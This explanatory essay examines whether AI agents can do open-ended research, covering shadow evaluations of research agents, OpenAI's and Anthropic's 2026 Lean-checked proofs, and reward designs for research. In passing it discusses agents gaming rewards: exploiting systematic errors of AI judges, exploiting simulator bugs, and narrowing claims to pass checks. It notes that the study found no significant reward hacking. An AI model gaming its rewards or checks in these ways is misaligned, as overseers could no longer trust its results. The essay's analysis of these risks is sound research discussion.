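Each agent began with its most ambitious idea, tested it on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and gave it up within ten hours when the results were poor. Neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. The second agent eventually argued that the kind of detector it wanted could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the agent's paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

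As with the searches for Vulcan, a failed test is weak evidence against an idea if the test would probably have missed a real effect. If a test on a small data set detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an idea that started with even odds still has about a 41% chance of being right after the test fails, which is a reason to run a better test.

The AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance over about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

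Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for agents. This agent also ran weak experiments and made no new contribution, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and left almost 100 hours unused. The agents therefore shared a difficulty in planning their resources, but not a reluctance to spend money.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they might have preferred their own approach after spending months on it. Either could have lowered the scores, but neither can explain the hours and budgets in the logs. The instructions are a more serious problem for interpreting the logs, because they required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure. This may have pushed the second agent towards its negative result.

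Some of the researchers who designed the study are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced their choices. The team asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand, and the median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of a "weak accept" or better. Of the 11 who answered a question about engineering, 9 expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve, but this did not happen. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

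### Whether short training tasks could cause this

Training on short tasks with checkable results could plausibly produce this behaviour. This is an inference, because the study did not compare models with different training.

In programming, an agent can often run a reliable test within seconds, so it makes sense to abandon an approach that fails. An agent that carries this habit into research will give up good ideas after poor experiments. Short tasks also offer little practice in throwing away two days of work and starting again, or deciding how to use the remaining four days.

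A reward for correctness can also favour modest aims. Suppose a program scores a report 1 if it has no false claims and 0 otherwise. If an ambitious claim has a 20% chance of passing and a narrow one has a 90% chance, training will favour the narrow claim, even if the ambitious one would be worth ten times as much to the field. The agents' heavily qualified papers are consistent with such a reward. So is their honesty, as Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking and the agents reported results that went against their original hypotheses.

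There are other possible explanations for the agents' behavior. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents misjudge time because they learned from people, who cannot revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. The agents also lost track of instructions when the software shortened the record of their work. A software fault made this worse by resetting one agent's session 14 times and the other's five. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on projects of different lengths and then give them all the same open question.

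In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the study's leaders say they expect agents to speed up checkable work, such as making existing systems more efficient, but doubt that this alone will lead to explosive progress. If agents sped up half of a project a hundredfold and the other half took as long as before, the whole project would go only about twice as fast. How much of AI research is checkable is still unknown.

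### OpenAI's mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Agents have done far better on open questions in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had proved that such a flow can. The company published a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

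According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, the proof involves a smooth external force on the fluid, which the official problem allows in a proof that smooth flow can break down. About 10,000 agents worked in parallel and found the proof after 88 hours. Translating it into Lean took another 17 hours. If all the agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did about 100 years of continuous work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that they produced roughly 130 billion tokens on this problem.

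A single verdict on 130 billion tokens contains at most one bit of information, so the system is unlikely to have learned to do this from many attempts of the same size. It more likely learned from much shorter problems and combined what it learned with an enormous search.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the problem as solved, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had not accepted the proof when it was announced. OpenAI said it would not claim the money.

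A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then compared the written proof with the Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that the Lean code often places stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the paper does. The computer check therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, this probably doesn't invalidate the result, because Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

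On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answered one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems.

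Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI had warned that results without one could contain mistakes. It withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and it also revised 14 others.

OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland recommends treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

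Later in October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This is the first half of another Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists checked whether about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem, and said on 10 November that it was satisfied that they did. The committee did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

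The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. He guesses that a solution to the second half of the problem is still far off because nobody has done similar groundwork for it. On this view, the model completed a long line of work whose early steps already existed.

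### What OpenAI has said about the training

OpenAI has published little about how it trained the model behind these results. It said in September that an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. This does not show what the model was rewarded for.

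Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* mentions speculation that the October papers were a by-product of training on unsolved problems with verifiable rewards. This is possible, because a success rate of around 9% would give a model something to learn from. But OpenAI describes the work as an evaluation, and there could be many problems that the model never solves, despite the overall rate.

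OpenAI said slightly more about an earlier model that reached gold-medal level on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* describes it as a general reasoning model trained with new reinforcement learning methods but not specifically for the Olympiad. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and three former medallists graded them. OpenAI may therefore have had a way to reward proofs without a formal checker, but nothing it has published shows whether the 2026 model used the same method.

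### What a proof checker supplies

A proof checker makes a very large search useful because it almost never accepts a wrong proof. Suppose agents write 1,000 proofs of a theorem and only one is right. A human expert who accepts 5% of wrong proofs would approve about 50 of them, so an approved proof would have only about a 2% chance of being right. A reliable checker would accept only the correct one.

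The checker also reduces the need for judgement during the search. When thousands of agents work in parallel, many can pursue hopeless ideas as long as one succeeds, and the checker determines when the work is done. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide when an idea had failed and whether a paper was good enough, and they made both decisions badly.

Agents can also check each lemma, a smaller result meant to help prove a larger one, before they build on it. This helps them catch mistakes early, but it doesn't show them which direction to take, because a correct lemma may not help prove the larger result.

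Even in mathematics, people have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they care about. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had worked on with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof has 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians ran several checkers on it and found every step valid.

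Someone outside the team also has to check carefully that the theorem at the top of the file matches the original conjecture. Nobody had reported doing so when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* appeared later that month. The number theorist James Maynard was nevertheless 98 or 99% certain that the proof was right.

On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which the fluid reaches infinite speed without an external force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that nobody outside their team had checked the result. The proof also depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.

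A checked proof can still have a delayed reward. Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics. Lean can confirm that Alpöge's theorem is true, but the proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet tell whether it contains ideas that will help with other problems, and finding out may take years.

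Most research has no automatic checker like the proof assistant Lean. A measurement can be wrong, an experiment can test a different question from the one intended, and a drug that works in mice can fail in people. Repeating an experiment can reduce some of these errors, but it takes time and money. Researchers also often change the question as they learn more, and a checker fixed in advance can't account for those changes.

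### Dividing credit between people and models

A successful result doesn't show how much a model contributed. Alpöge says he chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler problem he already understood. Claude then went far beyond what he could follow and supplied key steps. He provided the kind of judgement that was missing from the shadow evaluations, so his proof is weaker evidence about what agents can do alone.

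OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes also began with information from people. International Business Times reports that the company started after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Buckmaster had resolved a related problem, which turned out to concern the Euler equations for fluids without internal friction. The rumours contained no proof, but they suggested that the time was right to try.

Hindustan Times reports that in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had used Claude to discover a potential successor to CRISPR. The claim alone doesn't show how much of the work Claude did.

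If a model makes a discovery by building on unpublished findings from a group of biologists, a reward for the whole discovery would credit the model with the biologists' work. The most direct test of the model's contribution would be to re-run the search without those findings, as VinePPO re-runs an attempt from an intermediate point. A model that still made the discovery would deserve much more credit than one that did not. But the re-run would measure only what the findings added on that occasion, and the model's training data could contain related work by the same biologists.

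### Improving from one materials search to the next

A research agent could also improve over a series of projects. Tan, Tsang and Qian tested this in *Does Verbal Self-Reflection Transfer to Long-Horizon Scientific Discovery?*, a study for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. Their agents searched for new stable materials in a benchmark with 30 chemical systems, making eight attempts, or *episodes*, at each system.

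After each episode, an agent wrote down what it had learned and could use these notes in later episodes. As in the experiments with written memory on mathematical problems, its weights did not change. This reflection increased the yield by 4.6 new stable materials per episode for a model with 30 billion parameters, and by 6.5 for one with 122 billion. The yield also tended to rise from one episode to the next, which suggests that the notes helped.

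But the agents also explored less, trying fewer kinds of composition and concentrating on families of compounds that were already close to stable. This works when good materials are close together. In a system with few stable materials, the same approach could keep an agent near its first success, although the researchers did not test this directly.

The study is encouraging because the agents received useful measurements throughout each search and did not have to wait for a final result. But it covers a narrow kind of discovery, because the goal was fixed and the agents did not have to show that anyone could make the materials or would want to use them.

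### Training on expert judgement

Developers could train one model to predict the delayed reward by judging research as experts would, then train another to produce research that the first rates highly. The shadow evaluations offer some hope for this approach, because the AI reviewers were better at finding faults than the agents were at correcting them. But both papers were bad, so the evaluations cannot show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

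In *COGTRL*, Kumbhar, Mashetty and colleagues (2026) used a general language model as the judge. They trained models with 3 billion parameters to write a research plan for a given goal, such as an environmentally safe self-healing coating. The judge scored each step of the plan for qualities such as plausibility, novelty and likely impact, and also scored the reasoning the trained model wrote before each step. GRPO then made highly rated plans more likely.

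Training raised one model's average score from 38.0 to 52.6 on plans for AI research and from 42.5 to 55.6 on plans for materials science. The trained model did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter model without this training. In a blind comparison, human experts preferred the trained model's plans about 71% of the time.

The final scores came from two other AI judges, which agreed with human experts in 77% of cases. Random errors at this rate would only roughly halve the training signal (0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54), but a model can learn to exploit systematic errors, as agents did with rewards for single steps. Kumbhar and colleagues reduced this risk by using different judges for training and testing, but all the judges scored plans by the same criteria.

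The largest weakness is that nobody carried out the plans. A judge can notice that a plan ignores its goal, but can only guess the plan's impact. The experts are also an imperfect standard. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

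OpenAI, quoted in the blog Noahpinion, has reported a more ambitious use of AI judgement. Thousands of agents each studied the effects of disrupting one gene in the mouse brain and searched the literature for an explanation. Their ratings of novelty and scientific value agreed with those that human experts made independently. Such agents could help connect findings already in the literature, as the invention of PCR required. But agreement with experts doesn't show that a finding will prove useful. Experts can misjudge research, as when reviewers advised Mario Capecchi to drop the project that led to his Nobel Prize.

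Citation databases cover millions of papers, so they offer many more examples than experts can provide. But a model that learned to predict a paper's citations in its first three years would also learn their bias against novel work. Using citations over 14 years would reduce this bias, but the newest training examples would be 14 years old.

### Replaying past discoveries

A developer could train a model only on text from before a certain date, ask it what to investigate next, and reward it for choices that later proved valuable. For example, the developer could reward a model with a 1976 cut-off for proposing to use Chien's heat-resistant enzyme in Khorana's scheme for copying DNA. The developer would not have to wait several decades to give the reward, because we already know the answers to many past research questions.

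Kumbhar and colleagues used part of this design. The models they trained had knowledge only up to 2023, and the test questions came from papers published later, but their judges did not compare the plans with what the original researchers had done. The shadow evaluations are stricter because the answers were not public at all, but grading them took a lot of expert time. GRPO with 16 attempts per question would need 16 such reviews before a single update.

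Automatic grading would be cheaper but could penalise good answers that researchers did not use. A model that proposed an enzyme from *Thermus thermophilus* for PCR would be right, even though Cetus used one from *Thermus aquaticus*. Developers would also have to include failures, such as the search for Vulcan, in the training data, because a model trained only on successes could learn that persistence always works.

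An earlier cut-off date leaves more time to see which ideas succeeded, but less text for training a capable model. Later knowledge can also get into supposedly old data, for instance through a modern introduction to a historical paper, and a model could then earn rewards by reproducing the answer from its training data.

### Simulated laboratories and learning from observations

In a simulated laboratory, an agent can complete thousands of projects in the time one real project would take. The materials benchmark included 480 searches, with two models each running eight episodes in each of 30 systems. That is far more than most laboratories could run for one study. A developer could use such searches for training as well as testing, and could restart them from any intermediate state.

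A simulation is limited to the effects its designers put into it and the consequences of those effects, including ones they did not foresee. An agent trained in a 1960s simulator in which nothing could live above 71 °C would have learned to avoid the springs where Brock found bacteria. Training would also reward an agent for finding mistakes in the simulator, as Go-Explore found bugs in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Real experiments can expose such mistakes, but they bring back the delay and expense that simulation was meant to avoid.

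A model can learn from observations without anyone having to decide whether a project succeeded. Before each experiment, the model predicts what will happen, and training then raises the probability it assigns to the actual result. A laboratory plate with 384 samples, each measured on a scale of eight levels, provides up to 384 × 3 = 1,152 bits of information even if the project fails, while a pass-or-fail verdict on the project provides at most one bit. As with pre-training, much of the additional information may concern details that don't matter.

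Hindustan Times reports that in preliminary work led by Yong Liu at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a version of Alibaba's Qwen model became better at several other kinds of reasoning after training on questions about protein folding. Data about nature may teach skills that are useful beyond the original subject. This is indirect evidence about open research, because the questions had known answers and the model did not choose any experiments.

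A model rewarded only for accurate predictions could become very good at predicting the results of routine experiments and have no reason to propose an unusual one. Rewarding it for experiments whose results it predicted poorly would encourage exploration, but it could then collect random noise, which is always hard to predict. A better reward would measure how much each experiment improves the model's later predictions. Someone would still have to choose which predictions count, and in the 1970s few people would have included the behaviour of a bacterial enzyme at 95 °C.
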